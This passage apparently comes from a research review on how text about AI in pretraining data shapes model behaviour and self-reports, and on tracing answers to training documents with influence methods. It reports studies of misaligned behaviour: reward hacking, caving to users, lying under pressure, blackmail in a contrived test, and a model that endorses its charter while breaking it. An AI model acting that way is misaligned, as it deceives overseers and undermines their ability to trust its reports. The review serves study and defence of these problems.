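Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They kept harmful documents in the pretraining data and inserted short first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, in which an assistant reflects on the text in light of a constitution. They also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text so that the assistant would not appear only beside harmful material. The benefits shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the character in the comments.

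With matching post-training, models that saw the comments from the start of pretraining made safer choices in moral dilemmas about AI. Models that saw them only in midtraining did not, and neither did a model that never learned to predict the harmful documents. The advantage of starting early rather than in midtraining grew from about 4 points in a small model to 19 in a larger one. Tice and colleagues also found that, after post-training, positive documents worked better when used throughout training than in midtraining alone.

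Minder and colleagues' method suggests another way to treat a page that describes real misconduct by an AI, which is to keep the facts and add a comment on the conduct. The comments teach the model what the assistant values. They would not correct an error such as a false figure, which needs a different remedy because the model still trains on every word of the original.

### What models say about themselves

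Checking whether a model describes itself accurately requires comparing its account with its behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 model versions in nine evaluations of behaviours such as caving in to a user, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. They then asked each model to predict its own rates of these behaviours under different conditions. As a control, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the correlation between the predictions and the model's real behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no match.

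| What the model received | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than the model's own answers did. The newest and largest models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

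The one reliable effect of the word "you" was on harmful behaviours, where the rates models gave for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mostly a theory of AI assistants in general, with a favourable bias. They did not vary the training text, so they can't say where the theory comes from, but discussion of AI in that text is an obvious candidate. If so, a model trained on a false claim such as "modern assistants never give in to pressure" could say "I never give in to pressure" about itself. Testers might easily miss the error, because models already tend to describe themselves favourably.

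A model's statements and actions can also change independently. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models played dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

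The researchers then repeated the practice stage with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before and knew its rules about as well. A developer who only asked this model about its values would have missed the change. The result suggests that a small amount of post-training data can outweigh a lot of text about how an AI should act, at least in this artificial setting.

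Kutasov and colleagues found that, after training on the constitution documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". They take this to mean that the models had not fully adopted the Claude character. The released model Claude Opus 4.5 also showed this difference. Documents can evidently teach a model about a character without making it speak consistently as that character.

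Claims about consciousness are the hardest to check, because nobody knows the right answer. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that models that describe experiences may be reusing how people describe themselves in the training data. But in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models from three families more than a hundred questions and found that they consistently denied being sentient while attributing consciousness to humans. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

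Post-training probably explains some of the denials, and it can have side effects. *Who Put the I in AI?* cites research in which safety training made models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, and also to animals. Trying to change how a model describes itself may therefore change its answers on other subjects.

No published experiment seems to have varied the AI discourse in pretraining data and then checked whether the model's statements about itself were true. The personality tests by Tice and colleagues come closest, but they measured what the model would say in a situation, and nobody compared those answers with its behavior.

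### The dispute over removing AI discourse

Some AI safety writers want developers to filter out much of the discussion of AI risk, along with stories about hostile AI, and to add many documents in which AI systems help and protect people. They are not asking anyone to stop writing about the risks. They argue that behavior learned in pretraining is hard to remove later, that models are increasingly able to identify themselves as AIs, and that changing the data is cheap compared with the rest of training. Their best evidence for filtering is the fall from 45% to 31% in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

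One of that study's authors does not expect the team to recommend filtering. The author worries mainly that filtering would leave models much more ignorant about AI, just as people begin to rely on them for alignment research and for advice to policymakers and the public about AI risk. The concern is plausible, but nobody has measured how much knowledge the models would lose. A developer could do so by asking the filtered and unfiltered models factual questions about AI safety.

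Other critics argue that ignorance of the filtered material could make a model less safe. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. A model might discover, for example, how to do this during reinforcement learning even if it had never read about it. Without having read discussions of reward hacking, it would have less basis for telling a harmless exploit in a badly designed exercise from a serious breach of trust.

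A more basic objection is that misaligned behaviour may not come mainly from training on text about it. Power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them whatever its training text contained. If so, filtering could remove the early, clumsy signs of the problem without removing its cause. The two-choice questions can't settle this, because the models that answered them had little ability to pursue a goal.

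Results from Tice and colleagues weaken the case for filtering once good examples are available. They added positive documents to both filtered and unfiltered data. In the base models, filtering lowered the misalignment rate on article questions from 9% to 4%. After post-training, it lowered the rate only from 12% to 11% when the prompt called the model an AI assistant. When the prompt gave only answering instructions, the filtered model did slightly worse, at 16% against 13%. The team judged the gain too small to justify the work and the loss of useful text. They still allow for selective filtering, and they also suggest putting natural discussion of misalignment into context.

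Another reason to filter is to study what models report about consciousness. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) recommends removing text about consciousness from the training data of models used in this research, since a model could otherwise repeat what it had read. It acknowledges that this may leave the model less able to discuss the subject and would probably lower its overall quality. As a compromise, developers could hold the text back until late in training and save a copy of the model before adding it. Researchers could then question the saved copy, while users would get the model trained on all the text. Developers could use the same method to measure how AI discourse affects a model without removing it from training, although concentrating it at the end could strengthen its effect on behaviour.

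### Accurate but unflattering, false but reassuring

The invented page shows why a filter for accuracy and a filter for good examples would remove different text. The table lists three of the page's claims separately and adds a fourth claim that is false and unflattering.

| Claim about the experiment by Tice and colleagues | Accurate? | Filter for false claims | Filter for unflattering text about AI |
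|---|---|---|---|
| The unfiltered model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time | Yes | Keep | Remove |
| Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate to 9% | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| Filtering out discussion of AI also cut the rate to 9% | No | Remove or correct | Keep |
| Filtering out discussion of AI left the rate at 45% | No | Remove or correct | Remove |

The filters would give different results for the first and third claims. A developer who selected only for text that gives a good impression of AI would keep the invented page's reassuring error and lose the accurate finding that unfiltered models often chose badly. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used would probably drop both the whole page and a corrected version, because both mention AI alongside risk. It would also drop their paper, which contains the figure needed to correct the error.

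Correcting the page would probably have almost no effect on the model's habits, because it replaces one figure and leaves the page's portrayal of AI much the same. The experiment changed behaviour by removing about 9% of the training data or by adding billions of tokens on one theme. So even if good habits matter more than this statistic, as those who favour removal could argue, it would make sense to judge mixed pages by their accuracy and use separate documents to influence the model's behaviour.

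Those documents need checking too. Tice and colleagues' positive set includes invented research papers and news articles, so a model trained on it could learn to report studies and events that never happened. Anthropic's stories reduced misconduct even though they were clearly fictional, but the experience with Huckleberry Finn suggests that not every story will. A developer could also write up real cases in which a model admitted a mistake or declined to deceive someone, and include the failures from the same tests.

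## Tracing a model's answers back to training documents

Suppose a trained model answers that filtering out discussion of AI cut the misalignment rate to 9%. Its developer would want to know which training pages led to that answer, and whether their true or false parts were responsible. Searching for "9%" would not settle this, because on the invented page the figure appears only in the true sentence about adding documents. The false sentence, that filtering "had the same effect", contains no figure. The model could have learned the error from the false sentence, attached the true sentence's figure to the wrong method, or learned the error from another page.

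Researchers use training data attribution to try to separate these possibilities. Many of its methods build on influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

### The influence formula

influence = g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_document

The term g_answer is the gradient of the loss on the model's answer. It has one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The term g_document is the same thing for a training document. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which the rest of the training data holds the parameters firmly in place. The ᵀ turns the first list on its side so that the multiplication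 produces a single number. A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. (Some papers reverse the sign.)

A toy model has two parameters. The first controls how readily it gives "9%" when asked about the experiment, and the second controls how closely it links filtering with adding good documents. The loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the gradient for the answer "filtering cut the rate to 9%" is (−1, −2).

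| Sentence on the invented page | Gradient | Score without H | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding documents cut the rate from 45% to 9% (true) | (−3, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3/4 + 0/1 = 0.75 |
| Filtering had the same effect (false) | (0, −1) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0/4 + 2/1 = 2 |

The false sentence contributed more to the false answer, but a method that left out curvature would have given the true one a higher score. The true sentence's score is also positive, so accurate text can contribute to a false answer.

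Removing one of N training examples should raise the loss on the answer by about influence/N. In a collection of a million sentences, removing the false one would raise the loss by 0.000002, which is too little to detect. If 10,000 sentences repeated the claim with the same influence, removing them all would raise the loss by about 0.02 and make the answer about 2% less probable. This estimate for the group is only rough. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the scores of single documents do not add up to the effect of a group.

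The calculation is much harder for real models. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss couldn't fall further, but developers usually stop before then.

### Pages that contain a claim and pages that change an answer

Matlin and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which looks for the data that shaped it. A page can state a claim without having affected the answer, perhaps because the model had already learned the claim elsewhere, and pages that don't state the claim can still affect the answer.

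Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the difference by pretraining small models from scratch. The first, trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, correctly answered about 660 of 3,221 well-supported factual questions. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each learned fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model failed on only 261 of the facts the first had learned. It also answered some questions the first had missed, since removing "Warsaw" took away a wrong answer to questions about other capitals, and overall accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points.

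For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, the researchers checked whether attribution could find those sentences. With the best method, only 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With K-FAC, a method that approximates the Hessian, 66% mentioned just one half, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These may not be mistakes, because frequent mentions of a name may make a model more likely to give it as an answer. But a developer tracing the filtering error can expect many top-ranked pages that don't contain the false claim.

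The researchers also used a contrast score, which for this case would be

contrast = influence on "9%" − influence on "31%"

A page that helps the model with any question about the experiment raises both terms of the contrast, so most of its effect cancels, while a page that favours the false figure keeps a high score. The contrast changed the ranking considerably for some of the grammar rules the team tested, but for facts the ordinary ranking was already similar to the contrastive one.

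### Locating the false words

A document's score is normally the average over all its tokens, so a short false passage in a mixed document has little effect on it. If a 1,000-token page contains a 30-token false sentence whose tokens each score 2, and the rest score 0, the page scores 0.06. A page containing only that sentence would score 2.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much this dilution matters. They finetuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents supported each answer. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents. When they averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the method recovered 30%.

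They also changed the loss used to compute the gradients. The gradient of the standard loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token. If a model has learned the false figure so well that it gives "9%" a probability of 0.95, this factor shrinks the gradient at that token to a twentieth of what it would otherwise be, which makes the most thoroughly learned claim one of the hardest to trace. Removing the factor raised recovery to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%.

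The standard attribution methods did worse when more documents repeated the same fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recovery by one method fell from about 90% to below 10%. Attribution may therefore work worst on the myths that most need tracing. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive, but it would do less well on passages that use generic phrases such as "the same effect".

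Some evidence from pretraining suggests that working with tokens rather than whole documents helps. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who traced a small model's toxic output to its training data. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. Suppressing selected clusters of tokens instead, about 2% of the total, cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level with little loss of fluency. Toxic words are easier to recognise than false ones, but the same dilution problem applies to both.

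### Wrong examples and influential examples

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested a shortcut similar to skipping attribution and removing the most clearly wrong pages. They studied emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each method of removal.

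| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that the classifier rated least harmful | About 47% |

The researchers also had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and confidence. More influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlation was only moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. They have no convincing explanation of what else made an example influential.

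A document's influence also depended on the model. Filtering Olmo's data worked less well with other models' rankings than with Olmo's own, and on some datasets the rankings of two models were negatively correlated. A list of the most damaging pages for one model may therefore be less useful for filtering another model's data.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed the question that attribution asks. Instead of the gradient of one answer, they used the gradient of a concept's activation, meaning how strongly the model's internal activity points in a direction associated with a trait such as "evil":

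concept influence = g_conceptᵀ H⁻¹ g_document

In finetuning datasets where half of the examples were bad, training on only the 10–20% of examples ranked highest by the method could make a model substantially more "evil" than training on the whole set. With one dataset of insecure computer code, the full mixture produced a score near 1 out of 100, and the selected subset produced a score about ten times higher. Some versions of the method ran up to 20 times faster but sometimes failed when the training subject was far from the test questions, as with errors in school mathematics.

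For mixed AI safety pages, a concept such as overconfidence might be a workable target because it is more likely than a single figure, such as 31%, to have its own direction.

Both studies concern finetuning, so their effect sizes should not be applied to pretraining. More than a thousand examples of similar advice made up a fifth of Paulo and colleagues' data, while the pages about one experiment would be a tiny fraction of a web collection. Both studies also measured a broad trait rather than a fact. Their method of checking a ranking does apply to pretraining, as does the warning that accuracy and influence are different properties. A fact-checker can identify the false pages, but a developer with time to correct only some of them would need other evidence about which ones affect the model.

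### Disagreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training documents across seven models and five datasets. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models and shared words.

Methods from different families generally produced very different rankings. The correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. These predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods came from the same family, compared with 50% for guessing.

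Two methods can sometimes substitute for each other even when their correlation is low. Gradient methods with and without the Hessian often agreed on pairs even though their full rankings differed. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that leaving out the Hessian made their filter only slightly worse. But Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that disagreement between families of methods allows abuse, since somebody could try several methods and report the one that attributes the answer to the source they prefer to blame. A developer should choose the methods before looking at the results.

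### Why removal and retraining is the stronger test

An influence score predicts how a model would change if a document were missing from its training data. The direct test is to remove the document and retrain the model, and *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold-standard definition of influence. Retraining separately for every document is infeasible, but a developer can remove a group of suspected documents at once. Tice and colleagues did this for a whole subject when they trained their filtered model.

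Tests of influence methods need to include random removal as a baseline. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Removing a random half of the mixture cut the misalignment rate from 18.7% to 13.9%. An influence method cut it to 12.2%, so most of its apparent benefit came from having less data. Filtering with a language model that judged each example cut the rate to zero.

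Paulo and colleagues found influence better than ratings, which seems to contradict this result, but the two studies involved different tasks. Rosser and Lee needed to separate bad examples from good ones, which a reader can do easily. In Paulo and colleagues' main experiment, all the examples were bad, and the question was which mattered most. A developer may need a fact-checker for the first task and attribution for the second.

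Removing examples that influenced a habit can also fail to remove the habit. Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven ordinary habits from a finetuned Olmo 3 model, including its tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples did not reduce the habit, whichever of their ranking methods they used. Refusing harmful requests was the only habit they could reliably filter out. Most of the others appeared even in a model finetuned only on coding problems, so Rosser and Lee suspect that midtraining had already established them.

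Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) reports an even clearer case. SFT, or supervised finetuning, trains a model on example answers. The team finetuned two versions of a Gemini base model on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data. One version was trained on answers from a newer Gemini model, and the other on the original answers, which came from other companies' models. The version trained on Gemini answers often doubted that the year was 2026, while the other did not.

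The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to these prompts with the original ones removed the date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The team saw the same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test when it replaced or dropped 540 prompts that involved role-play. The team had proposed seven reasons why filters might fail, and its experiments made some of them less likely.

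| Proposed reason | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the behaviour get past the filter | Still possible |
| Unrelated answers carry hidden traits between models that share the same starting weights | Unlikely, because the two Gemini models started from different weights |
| Finetuning revives a Gemini character learned in pretraining | A simple version is unlikely, because the behaviours responded differently |
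| The remaining examples imply an assistant that would also behave this way | Still possible, with mild support |
| The prompts leave the right behaviour unclear, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion |
| The choice of prompts itself causes the behaviour | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion |
| Pretraining fixed the behaviour for good | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion |

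Google DeepMind argues that attribution suits behaviours that depend on a few examples. If any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour, removing a few examples changes nothing. A specific false figure is more likely than a general habit to depend on a few examples, though a model could learn a widely copied myth from any large enough part of the data.

Replacing text may therefore be a more informative test than deleting it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both on the same influential finetuning examples, 2.5% of the data, to change how often four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in them changed the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. However, rewriting does not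 always work. When Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from all their training examples, the finetuned model still used it as often.

Deleting the false sentence from the invented page would leave "9%" beside a discussion of the same experiment, and the model might still give that figure as the rate after filtering. Changing the sentence to "Filtering cut the rate only to 31%" would give the model a competing answer to learn.

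### The case for steering pretraining with attribution

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution to discover properties of useful or harmful text, not just to rank pages. Developers can turn a property into a filter that takes little compute and works on later training runs, whereas a ranking applies to the run that produced it. For example, if the pages behind several false answers all stated a figure without naming the experiment it came from, a developer could look for that pattern elsewhere.

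The paper reports no new experiments, and it distinguishes what each kind of evidence supports. An influence score is evidence that a page contributed to an answer. Showing that the missing source was the reason requires ruling out other features of the page, such as its length or topic. A controlled trial is needed to show that filtering for the pattern helps, and even a successful trial would not prove that the explanation was right.

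The main objection is the amount of computing attribution requires, since a developer might learn as much by testing a few simple filters directly. Matlin and colleagues accept that their proposal fails if filters found through attribution do no better on new text than ordinary quality classifiers and similar tools that use the same total computing. Nobody has yet run that comparison.

### A procedure for one false answer

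1. Choose a question with one true and one false answer, such as 31% and 9% for the effect of filtering. Train a small model on the full collection and confirm that it prefers the false answer, because there is nothing to trace if it never learned the claim.
2. Rank the documents by the contrast between the two answers, using gradients from that same model. Add a keyword search and a method from another family, and keep the candidates from each.
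3. Inspect the highest-scoring spans in each document, not just its total score. Record whether each span asserts the false claim, rejects it, or says something true that the model may have misapplied.
4. Make one copy of the collection without the selected documents and another in which only their false spans are corrected. For comparison, make several copies that each lack a random set of documents of similar length on the same subject.
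5. Retrain the small model on every copy, keeping the order of the remaining data the same, and repeat with several random seeds. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 730 hours on high-end chips, a small fraction of the time needed for one of Tice and colleagues' models.
6. Compare the probabilities of both answers, in several wordings, with those of the models trained after random removal. Check other facts from the same pages for damage.

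The results would help to show which part of the pages was responsible.

| Which change makes "9%" less likely than random removal does? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both removal and correction | The false spans produced much of the error |
| Removal only | Another part of the pages did, possibly the true sentence containing "9%" |
| Correction only | Other text still supports the error, but the correct figure competes with it |
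| Neither | Other pages are enough to produce the error, or the ranking missed the important ones |

If neither change works, the developer should search for paraphrases of the claim and repeat the test with a larger group of pages before abandoning the ranking. If one works, the developer should confirm the result on a larger model before applying the change to the full collection.
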